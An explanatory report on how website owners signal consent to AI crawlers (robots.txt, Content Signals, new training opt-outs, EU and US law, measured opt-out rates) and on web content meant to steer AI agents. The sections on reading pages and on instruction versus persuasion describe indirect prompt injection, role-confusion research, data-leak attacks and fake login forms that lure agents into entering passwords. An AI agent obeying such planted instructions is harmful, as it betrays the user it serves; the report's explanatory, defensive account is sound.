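# Web publishers' consent signals and web content written to steer AI agents

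## Who visits websites automatically, and how do AI agents read a page?

Programs have visited websites almost since the web began. In 1993, an MIT undergraduate wrote a program that followed links from site to site to measure how fast the web was growing (Kim, Bock and colleagues, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). Search engines soon ran similar programs, known as crawlers or bots, to find out what each page contained. AI companies now also run programs that collect pages to train language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), look up pages to answer questions, and increasingly open pages in a browser to book flights or fill in forms.

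Many website owners publish consent signals, which are machine-readable statements about what automated visitors may fetch or what AI companies may use the content for. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site where owners can ask all automated visitors, or ones they name, not to fetch some or all pages. Some owners also publish steering content, which is web content written to change what an AI system says or does. Some marketers and attackers post it on other people's sites. Whether consent signals or steering content have any effect depends on which program is visiting and what happens to the page after the program fetches it.

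### Four kinds of visitor

OpenAI documents three programs with separate purposes. GPTBot is a training crawler that collects pages in bulk, which may be used to train OpenAI's models. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler that gathers pages for the index behind ChatGPT's search answers. ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher that requests a page in response to what a person has just asked ChatGPT. Whether such fetchers must obey robots.txt is disputed. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User for the same three purposes, respectively.

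A crawler's name indicates its purpose more than the software behind it. A site can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot, but if it allows both, OpenAI may crawl the site once and use the results for both purposes. Google's main crawler collects pages for both its search engine and its AI products.

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading web pages and sometimes clicking, filling in forms or buying things. Examples include ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome. Unlike a user-triggered fetcher, which typically only downloads a page's code, a web agent operates a real browser. Sometimes that browser runs on the user's own computer, so the agent's requests come from a home internet connection, as an ordinary visitor's would.

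Websites sort these visitors mainly by the user agent string, a line of text in each request in which the visitor identifies itself. The string is weak evidence of who is visiting. Kim and colleagues logged traffic to 36 of Duke University's websites over 40 days in early 2025 and found 19,250 different strings, of which 405 belonged to known bots. Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of more than a fifth of all websites, warns in its documentation that any program can send any string. OpenAI's sample string for OAI-SearchBot begins with exactly what a Chrome browser on a Mac sends and names the crawler only in the last few words, so deleting those words would leave an ordinary browser's string.

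Some bots pretend to be bots that websites are more willing to admit. *The Agentic Web Index*, a running count by Known Agents, a company that identifies bots for website owners, reports that about 0.4% of pageviews come from visitors that claim to be Googlebot, Google's search crawler, but fail an identity check. These checks use evidence that is harder to forge than a name, either the list of network addresses that a crawler's operator publishes or a cryptographic signature on each request.

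A web agent doesn't need to fake its user agent string, because its browser already sends an ordinary one. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, put seven web agents and 56 students through the same flight booking, shopping and forum tasks on a website built for the experiment. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the agents, but the others could be identified by their behavior. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Ctrl key even when its browser reported a Mac, where a person would use Cmd. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement told agents from people almost without error. The test was narrow, and developers could remove such quirks. Still, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, could also tell all six of their agents from human visitors, using technical traces of the connection and the browser,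 even though some of the agents got past every barrier in the experiment. So a site that studies its visitors closely can probably spot a web agent today, but a site that reads only user agent strings cannot.

### Crawling in exchange for readers

For most of the web's history, site owners had a good reason to let crawlers in. A search engine copied their pages into its index and sent back readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) calls this an unwritten bargain and collects measurements of its decline. The most direct is Cloudflare's published ratio of the pages a company's crawlers request to the visits the company sends back. In July 2026 the ratio was near 5 for Google, near 190 for the AI search company Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic, down from about 70,900 for Anthropic in June 2025.

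These ratios make search engines look somewhat better than they should. A training crawler brings no readers by design, clicks from phone apps often arrive without a label showing where they came from, and Cloudflare sells the tools sites use to block or charge crawlers. But the errors would have to be very large to close the gap with Google.

Google itself may be sending fewer readers to websites. Since 2024 it has placed an AI-written summary above the results of some searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to have their browsing tracked. Of these searches, 18% produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in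 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

It is unclear how much of this the summaries caused. Google wrote one for 53% of searches of ten words or more but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches, and someone who types the name of a shop would probably have clicked a result with or without a summary. Pew also had to reconstruct what people saw by running their searches again in April. The figures show a difference between two sets of searches but don't measure how many clicks were lost because of the summaries.

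Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), based on data from the analytics company Chartbeat, found the steepest losses of search visitors among small publishers. But average weekly page views across all the publishers in the data fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because readers came by other routes. Axios considers a fall of that size normal. AI assistants are not yet an important route, accounting for 0.1% of human pageviews according to Known Agents.

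Bots make up a large part of the audience. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports Known Agents' figures for the 90 days to late November 2026. Bots accounted for around 34% of pageviews, and about 29% of that bot traffic was AI-related, so AI-related bots made up roughly one pageview in ten. Deck describes the 5,000 or more websites as randomly selected, but Known Agents states in its methodology that they are not a random sample. They are sites that use its analytics, and their owners may well have installed the product because they already had problems with bots, which would make the bot share too high. Another bias lowers the share, because the company counts only the bots it recognizes and presumably records a web agent that passes for a person as a person.

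Other counts of bot traffic range from a fifth to more than half of the total. *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the low figure, which comes from the publisher of The Times and The Sun. Chowdhury cites the high figures, from Cloudflare and the security company Imperva. Much of the difference arises because the companies count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Automated share |
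| --- | --- | --- |
| News UK, in Abu-Fadel | Traffic to its own sites, six months to September 2026 | About 20% |
| Known Agents | Pageviews on sites that use its analytics, 90 days to November 2026 | 34% |
| Imperva, in Chowdhury | All requests to customers' sites, including those between programs, 2025 | Above 53% |
| Cloudflare, in Chowdhury | Requests for web pages on its network, June 2026 | 57.5% |

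Training crawlers account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to the security company HUMAN Security (cited in Fortune, 2026). The company also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. That growth must have started from a very low level, because the web agents that Known Agents can identify still make up no more than 0.2% of traffic in any category of website.

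### From web page to model

Suppose a person asks an assistant which of two hotels accepts dogs. The language model cannot open a web page itself, so it writes a request, and an ordinary program fetches the page from the hotel's server and converts it into something the model can read. Plain text, the simplest form, keeps only the words. Markup, such as the page's HTML code or the browser's internal tree of page elements, also preserves headings, links, buttons and their labels. A rendered snapshot is a picture of the page as it would appear on a screen. According to Wang and colleagues, web agents work from the tree of elements, annotated screenshots or both.

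The format affects what the model can notice. In plain text, a stranger's review and the hotel's own policy may end up on neighboring lines, and text hidden from people, such as white letters on a white background, looks like any other text. A screenshot leaves out the hidden text but includes deceptive pop-ups and banners, which *LoginTrap* (2026) lists among the ways to manipulate an agent. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested the effect of format in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarized web pages containing planted instructions for AI systems. Compliance with those instructions reached 8% among smaller models when the pages were in plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% with formats that preserved the page's structure.

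The program then adds the converted page to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next words. The context already holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. The model processes all of this as one sequence, which special markers divide into roles such as user, assistant (the model itself) and tool (anything that came from outside). Developers train the model to obey the user and to treat tool text as information. An agent repeats this process at every step, reading the new page and then choosing the next click or request.

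Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a word processor does not carry out an instruction typed into a document. A language model receives both as natural language in the same context. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard boundary between the two.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to find out why role labels fail. They put different role labels around identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from that activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening and found that style overrode the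 labels. The probe gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labeled as the user's words.

The same thing happened with text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label, as an order on a web page does when an agent reads it. The measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when it measured the most.

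Application developers have tried to make the source of untrusted text more obvious, with little success so far. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a small study, presented such text to models as tool output, which was meant to make them trust it less. It found no benefit, and the models often did worse.

### Instruction and persuasion

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is an instruction placed in outside content so that a model reading the content follows that instruction instead of its user's. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on the researchers' own applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In direct prompt injection, a user types text designed to make the model break its developer's rules, whereas an indirect attacker never talks to the model. The user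 is then usually the victim and may never see the injected text. The motive need not be hostile, since some of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on real websites were there to protect a site's content from AI systems.

Steering content can also work without giving instructions. Instead of planting an instruction to recommend it, the hotel could publish a flattering comparison of itself with other hotels in the area and leave the model to draw the conclusion. The two methods call for different defenses. A model has no reason to obey a web page, so perfectly separating instructions from data would stop injection. But pages have to influence the model's answers to be worth fetching, and a misleading comparison works through that same influence, so the model has to assess whether the source is credible.

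Some cases fall in between. *LoginTrap* distinguishes explicit malicious instructions from deceptive page design and social engineering, which also work on people. A fake login form contains no command addressed to an AI system, but an agent that mistakes it for a normal step in its task may enter its user's password.

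## How can a publisher say yes or no to AI use?

Publishers can choose from about ten kinds of consent signal, and most of those who refuse AI training do so in robots.txt, a format Martijn Koster designed in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, published a specification for it in 2022. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, still defines how crawlers should read the file.

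### One file, line by line

Suppose a news site wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but stay out of training data. Its owner could publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The file has three groups, each with a crawler's name followed by rules for that crawler. The owner uses `Disallow: /` to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to fetch nothing. The rule covers every page because every page's path begins with a slash. `Allow: /` opens the whole site to OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler. The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. Those crawlers may fetch anything outside the drafts folder. In the Content-Signal line, the owner accepts use in search but refuses use in AI training.

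The file also leaves the drafts open to OAI-SearchBot, an easy mistake to make, because a crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the asterisk group. To keep it out, the owner has to repeat the last line in the second group. Two rules in that group would then match a page in the drafts folder, and the crawler must follow the longer one, so the drafts would be closed and the rest of the site open. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule. A page that no rule matches is open. Crawler names are not case-sensitive, but paths normally are.

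The Content-Signal line is not part of RFC 9309. The standard lets crawlers interpret extra lines as long as this does not affect how they read the ordinary rules, and a crawler that doesn't recognize the line can skip it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a line states a preference about use after access and doesn't change any path rule. So a training crawler without its own group in the example could fetch nearly the whole site and still comply fully with RFC 9309. The pages would stay out of a training set only if the crawler's operator chose to honor `ai-train=no`.

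If a crawler can't get the file, the error code determines what it should do. If the code is between 400 and 499, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may fetch anything. If the code is between 500 and 599, meaning the server has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, although after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing instead.

A firewall that blocks bots often returns 403 ("forbidden"). If it does so for robots.txt, the standard's rule for the 400s treats the site as having no restrictions. Gary Illyes, a Google employee and co-author of the standard, warned about this in 2023 after complaints that Google was ignoring sites' rules (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Will Ignore Robots.txt Rules If It Serves A 4xx Status Code*, 2023). The firewall may well block the pages too, but a crawler that gets past it doesn't violate the standard. The problem seems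 to be uncommon. When Mehri and colleagues requested robots.txt from 600 startup websites in October 2026, seven returned 401, 403 or 429 ("too many requests", which Google treats differently). Another 11 returned an ordinary web page, which contains no rules and therefore allows everything.

All of this depends on the crawler's cooperation. The crawler fetches the file, finds its group and applies the rules to itself, and the server doesn't check that it does. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who need real protection to use something like a password. They also warn that anyone can read the file, so listing a private folder there reveals its location.

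### Crawler names instead of uses

The classic robots.txt rules can express only which crawler may fetch which path. Site owners usually object to a use of their content, such as training, which these rules cannot express. Dobler (2026) writes in *Google*, an article for the German web design magazine Dr. Web, that Google also separates access from use, with robots.txt governing access and separate controls for AI training and AI answers.

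Owners have worked around this by using a crawler's name as a stand-in for what it does with their content, which works only if the crawler has a single purpose and the owner has heard of it. Mehri and colleagues checked for seven names connected with AI training, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and ByteDance. An owner who refuses all seven has not refused a company that starts crawling later.

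Crawlers with several purposes, such as Googlebot, are harder to deal with. An owner who blocks Googlebot to prevent AI use also removes the site from Google's search results. Google partly addresses this with Google-Extended, a name owners can use in robots.txt to allow or refuse some uses of their content by Google's generative models. Rules under that name do not change what Googlebot fetches. Common Crawl's CCBot offers no such choice. It gathers pages for research, archiving and AI training, and owners can't refuse one use without refusing the others.

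### Signals that name a use

Most of the newer signals try to fix this by naming the use. They differ in who backs them and where an owner puts them. Some go in robots.txt, some in a separate file, and some in the page's code or an HTTP header, a line the server sends with the page.

| Signal | Proposed by | Where the owner puts it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare, 2025 | Line in robots.txt | Company convention |
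| Content-Usage | IETF working group on AI preferences | Line in robots.txt, or HTTP header | Draft standard |
| Shared training signal | Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, 2026 | Group in robots.txt | Individual draft, with support promised by four companies |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Community group at the web standards body W3C | File, HTTP header or page code | Final group report (2024), not on W3C's standards track |
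| noai tag | The art platform DeviantArt, 2022 | Page code | Informal convention |
| ai.txt | Academic researchers, 2025 | Separate file | Community proposal |
| llms.txt | Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, 2024 | Separate file | Community proposal |
| Really Simple Licensing | A group of publishers and technology companies, 2025 | License file linked from robots.txt | Published specification |
| terms.txt | Chowdhury, 2026 | Separate file | Proposal with a prototype |

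Content Signals cover three uses: search, AI input and AI training. AI input means giving the page to a model while it answers a question. The site owner can set each use to yes or no, or leave it out to express no preference. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a setting for how far a system may reuse the content, with the levels immediate, reference and full. These signals don't stop a crawler, but Chowdhury notes that Cloudflare can withdraw its "Verified" status from bots that abuse the setting, which matters to crawler operators because so many sites use Cloudflare's network.

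The IETF set up its working group on AI preferences almost two years ago to produce a common standard. The group's two documents divide the work. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defines the uses, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) specifies how to connect a preference with content. An owner who objects to training would write `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, either in robots.txt or in the header of a single page or file. The header is useful for a photograph or PDF that needs different treatment from the rest of the site. The group's charter rules out enforcement. The group had planned to submit the vocabulary for publication in August 2026, but at the end of October OpenAI still described it as ongoing work.

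On October 30, 2026, several large AI companies went ahead with a simpler signal. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes to keep the grammar of robots.txt and name a use where the crawler's name normally goes. An owner can refuse AI training for the whole site by writing a group for `__usage_ai-training` and adding `Disallow: /`. The usual path rules apply, so another line can exempt a folder of press material. One reason to reuse the old grammar is that Google's software for reading robots.txt drops any line it does not recognize, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, and the new group contains only familiar kinds of lines.

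None of the companies honored the signal when they announced it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start honoring it on February 1, 2027, that Google plans to follow early that year, and that Anthropic has begun the work but given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months", calls the effort voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will stay in place.

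The signal has gaps that an owner could easily miss. KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) explains that an asterisk group never counts as a refusal of training, even if it closes the entire site. Obedient crawlers without a group of their own would still stay away from such a site, but if a company already has the pages from another source, the owner has expressed no preference about training on them. Some owners will also have to act to keep the protection they have, because on March 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop accepting two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out.

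The signal will also block more uses at some companies than at others. Kelley's draft covers training only. Rijo reports that Google will also keep a site that uses the signal out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, because Google plans to treat the new group like a block on Google-Extended. At Google, the signal therefore won't help a publisher who wants to appear in Gemini's answers but not in its training data. Using the signal will not change a site's rankings in ordinary Google or Bing search.

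It's too early to tell whether the draft will become the standard. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and it expires in May 2027 unless its author renews it or the working group adopts it. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out how the companies' plans relate to the unfinished standards process and to policy debates over search and competition. Still, promises from four of the largest operators probably matter more in the short run than the draft's formal status. If the companies keep their promises, a site owner will be able to refuse all four with one signal.

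The TDM Reservation Protocol is older. It lets rightholders declare that they reserve the right to text and data mining (TDM) under EU copyright law, which uses the term for the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Few sites use the protocol. A noai tag is a single word in a page's code that asks AI developers not to use the page. Because it applies to individual pages, it suits artists whose portfolios are on platforms where they cannot edit robots.txt.

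An ai.txt file lists what AI systems may and may not do with a site's content, but according to its proposal, nothing enforces the list. The similarly named llms.txt file is instead a short plain-text guide that points language models to the pages its author considers most useful. Owners who write one usually want AI systems to read their site, though models may not use the file. Owners sometimes add a sentence refusing AI training to an llms.txt file, but a crawler that looks for a fixed code will miss it because it is written in ordinary language.

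Many publishers would allow AI use for a price, and Really Simple Licensing and terms.txt let them set terms for it. With Really Simple Licensing, robots.txt points to a machine-readable license whose terms may include payment or attribution. Chowdhury's terms.txt goes further by letting the owner allow, refuse or charge for each of five purposes (search, agents, AI training, archiving and research) in each part of a site. In the sample file, search crawlers can access news articles for free, while training crawlers pay $0.002 per request.

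Unlike the other proposals, terms.txt includes a procedure for the server to apply the terms. A crawler signs its request cryptographically and declares its purpose, and the server then delivers the page with a signed receipt, asks for payment or refuses. In Chowdhury's tests, run on a single machine without real internet traffic, this added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. A signature proves who declared a purpose but not that the declaration was true, and Chowdhury concedes that no protocol can prevent training on a page once the crawler has it. Crawler operators also have little reason to sign requests for pages they can get without signing. The proposal would help a publisher mainly if large AI companies agreed to take part, and none has yet.

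### Legal force in the European Union

EU law gives some of these signals legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if rightholders have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. After a valid opt-out, a developer needs a license to train on the work.

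Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. To meet this duty, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commit to using crawlers that follow RFC 9309 and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, points out that signing the code does not establish compliance with copyright law, and that opt-outs in other appropriate forms remain valid. The European Commission consulted on reservation protocols from December 2025 to January 2026, but by October it had not published a list of accepted ones.

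The directive does not specify which signals count, and national laws differ. Of the five countries that Lawenda compares, Germany recognizes an opt-out for online works only if it is machine-readable, and the Czech Republic and Hungary also require machine-readable means. Poland requires metadata as well. Slovakia's law does not specify a form, although courts have to interpret it in line with the directive. A sentence in a website's terms of use might therefore be a valid opt-out in one country but not in another.

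In the leading case on this question, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had included his picture in a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The agency that offered the picture had banned automated programs in its terms of use, in ordinary English. In 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg suggested in passing that such a sentence might be machine-readable. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg was more cautious in December 2025. It called the question disputed and said the machine-readability requirement was open to any technology, with robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol among the forms under discussion. But it judged the ban by the technology of 2021, when LAION collected the picture, was not satisfied that programs of that time could process such a sentence, and ruled against Kneschke. The court did accept that an agency's opt-out can count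 as the photographer's own, which matters because the people who run websites often don't hold the rights to what is on them.

By this reasoning, the same sentence could be a valid opt-out today, because language models can easily read terms of use. But a crawler that collects billions of pages does not normally run a language model over each site's terms, and the ruling does not specify how much effort a developer must make. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on September 3, 2026, and is due to rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

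Courts elsewhere have reached different results on robots.txt, on different facts. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. The Dutch ruling is a concern for publishers who rely on listing crawlers by name. A signal that refuses a use, such as `ai-train=no`, would seem to meet the court's objection better, but no court in these cases has tested one.

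The EU's highest court may soon settle part of this question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he considered the questions about training inadmissible but answered them anyway. In his view, the permission in Article 4 normally covers training, but developers must not use obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. He names robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable ways to opt out, and says even a reservation in terms of use could suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, although they often follow such advice, and they have not set a date for the judgment.

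Szpunar treats AI answers separately from training. In his view, a chatbot that fetches a news article and builds an answer from it is making an online use of the article, so the special EU right of press publishers applies. The provider may still summarize the facts, but he thinks it goes too far if it bypasses a paywall or a block against scraping, or if it repeats so much of the article's wording that nobody needs to read the original. For AI answers, a technical barrier would therefore give a publisher a clearer case than a training opt-out.

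### Legal force in the United States

US copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). AI companies in the US defend training as fair use, which does not require the copyright owner's permission, so a publisher who wants a US court to enforce robots.txt needs another legal basis.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring its robots.txt files. The Act forbids circumventing technical measures that effectively control access to a work. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025 and compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler can request a page without a password or key, whatever the file says. A publisher that puts its articles behind a login has a stronger argument under the same law. The decision is consistent with the robots.txt standard, which warns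 that its rules are not a form of access authorization. The judge did not decide in that ruling whether training on the articles infringed Ziff Davis's copyright.

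## How many sites refuse AI crawlers, and who decides?

The share of websites that refuse AI crawlers varies widely with the kind of site counted. In October 2026, 1.3% of roughly 3.4 million sites from five European countries had an opt-out from AI training. Among top news publishers, 79% block at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal's *More news sites default to blocking AI crawlers*, which cites an analysis by the company BuzzStream. For many of the small sites that refuse, the hosting company or shop software supplier wrote the refusal without the site's owner deciding to refuse.

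Researchers noticed the gap between large and small sites early. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites whose text went into three datasets for training AI models. According to Lawenda, restrictive robots.txt rules covered 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text, but only 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same datasets. The audit also found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and that websites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more than any other developer's.

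News publishers were among the first to react to AI crawlers. Fletcher's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, published by the Reuters Institute, used archived robots.txt files to track the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries through 2023. By the end of that year, 48% of them blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern on popular sites in general, where rules for AI crawlers surged at first and then grew more slowly.

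All these studies covered popular sites or sites that AI developers had already used. None separated the rules that site owners wrote from the rules that came with their software.

### Five national webs

Lawenda looked for opt-outs on ordinary websites, starting with every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, recorded between July and September 2026. For Poland, Lawenda added domains from older crawls and from links, so the Polish figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. A crawler requested each site's home page, its robots.txt file and a few other files that can carry a consent signal. It reached 3,445,751 sites, of which 45,837 had an opt-out. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, about 1% in Hungary, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

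Lawenda counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt blocked at least one AI crawler by name from the whole site, if it used a signal such as `ai-train=no` or a noai tag, or if it refused AI training in plain language in one of a few fixed files. The count excluded sites that block every crawler with an asterisk group, because such a rule doesn't mention AI use. Including them would raise the range to 1.19–4.03%.

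The count seems accurate for what it covers. In a check of 300 sites, labels from a language model that wasn't shown the results matched Lawenda's classification on all but one. The check for missed opt-outs was less precise, and the final rules may have missed up to about 17% of them.

However, among sites that opt out by listing crawlers, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) name only one company's crawlers. The opt-out figures therefore include sites that refuse only OpenAI as well as sites that refuse every company.

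In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs rely mainly on crawler rules or Content Signals in robots.txt, and at most 1.73% rely mainly on the TDM Reservation Protocol. Two thirds of German sites link to a page of terms or legal notices, but counting opt-outs that appear only there would raise the German total by just about 5%. So the German dispute over opt-outs in terms of use affects few sites, although one of them may be a photo agency with millions of pictures.

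Sites on the Tranco list, a ranking of popular websites that researchers use, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. The data don't measure whether owners of small sites lack the skills or time to refuse, and the gap may have other causes. A small shop may want AI assistants to find it, and a large news site has more text that AI companies want.

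### One setting, thousands of shops

Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with templates from website platforms and with one another to find out who had written each opt-out. A file was a vendor default if it matched the template of a company that refuses AI training unless the customer changes the setting, and a vendor option if it matched a template whose opt-out the site owner has to switch on. Files that matched no template but were identical on two or more sites probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classified the rest as individual files.

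Vendor defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from one company, Shoptet, whose software runs online shops in both countries. Its help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. By default, Shoptet allows search, expresses no preference about AI answers and refuses training. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November 2026 and found these values already selected.

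The default was only a few months old. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all shops in one release. Without Shoptet's template, 0.84% of the Czech sites would have had an opt-out instead of 3.82%, so one software release seems to have more than quadrupled the measured rate in about a month.

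Few site owners change the default setting. The platform IdoSell blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant sets a switch to admit them, and 95% of 2,558 Polish shops on it carried the block. Among Shoptet's shops, 60% in the Czech Republic, 62% in Slovakia and 67% in Hungary had the opt-out. About 1% had a Content-Signal line that permits all uses, and the rest had no such line. Hardly any owners turn on the opt-out when it is off by default. On Squarespace, a website builder, 0.19% of sites used the setting. Among sites that use Cloudflare's network, between 0.32% and 2.09% had Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, a ready-made file that opts sites out of AI training.

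These defaults also explain most of the difference between countries. When Lawenda controlled for each site's platform, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany shrank from 3.24 to 0.33 percentage points, and the Slovak gap shrank almost as much. The Czech Republic and Slovakia word their copyright laws differently but share a dominant shop platform. The Polish gap barely changed, because more of the Polish opt-outs come from individual files and from Cloudflare's file. These results probably overstate the role of platforms somewhat, because Lawenda identified each platform from the robots.txt file itself, so a shop that replaced the standard file is counted as having no platform.

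Individual files are the most common source in Poland, Hungary and Germany, at 42%, 51% and 58% of opt-outs. These figures are upper bounds on the share that owners wrote themselves, because 43% of the individual files in Lawenda's check looked program-generated. When trivial differences such as the site's own address were ignored, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a file that resembled no other, so by that measure at most about one site in 230 has an owner who wrote an AI opt-out.

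### Sites missing from the lists

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely gets into the archive or onto a list of domains taken from it. Any count of opt-outs based on such a list will miss some of the sites that refuse most clearly.

The error can be measured for Slovakia because its domain registry publishes a list of all 493,505 registered domains. Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random and reached 7,787, of which 4.30% had an opt-out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate on Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites was 2.94%, so the list understated the rate by about a third. Almost all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. These made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it. Other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups.

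Vendors also make fewer of the decisions in the random sample. Their defaults account for 30% of its opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list, while individual files account for 47%, compared with 22%. Shoptet's shops don't block CCBot, so Common Crawl keeps collecting them while it loses sites whose owners chose to block it. The large vendor shares on the other four lists are probably too high for the same reason, but nobody knows by how much because the other registries don't publish their domains.

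Uptake of optional settings is also probably several times higher than the figure of at most 2.09%, which comes from the Common Crawl lists. Cloudflare's managed file blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the Slovak sample that used the file were absent from the Common Crawl list. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains used the file, which also suggests higher uptake. Owners who must switch on an opt-out almost certainly still do so far less often than owners on platforms like IdoSell keep one that is already on, but the gap is smaller than the lists indicate.

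### Is a default a choice?

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform or hosting company sets for its users, whether or not the site owner agrees with it. Because EU law gives the opt-out to rightholders, an AI developer could argue that a default in a shop's settings is not the rightholder's decision.

There are decent arguments on the other side. The setting is visible, the owner can change it, and a shop that uses a platform accepts many of its technical decisions. The appeal court in the Kneschke case also let an agency opt out for the photographer, but that agency was a licensee under a contract. A shop platform usually just stores the product texts, which may belong to the shop, a manufacturer or a copywriter. Its authority to reserve rights in them therefore looks weaker, though the law on this point is unsettled.

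Owners' preferences are also unknown. If only 5% of IdoSell's merchants admit AI crawlers, the other 95% may agree with the block, or they may never have opened the page with the switch. The same doubt applies to sites without an opt-out, because a shop whose platform writes no signal stays open to AI crawlers without its owner having decided anything. If a default refusal doesn't count because nobody chose it, it is hard to treat silence as permission for the same reason, although EU law does.

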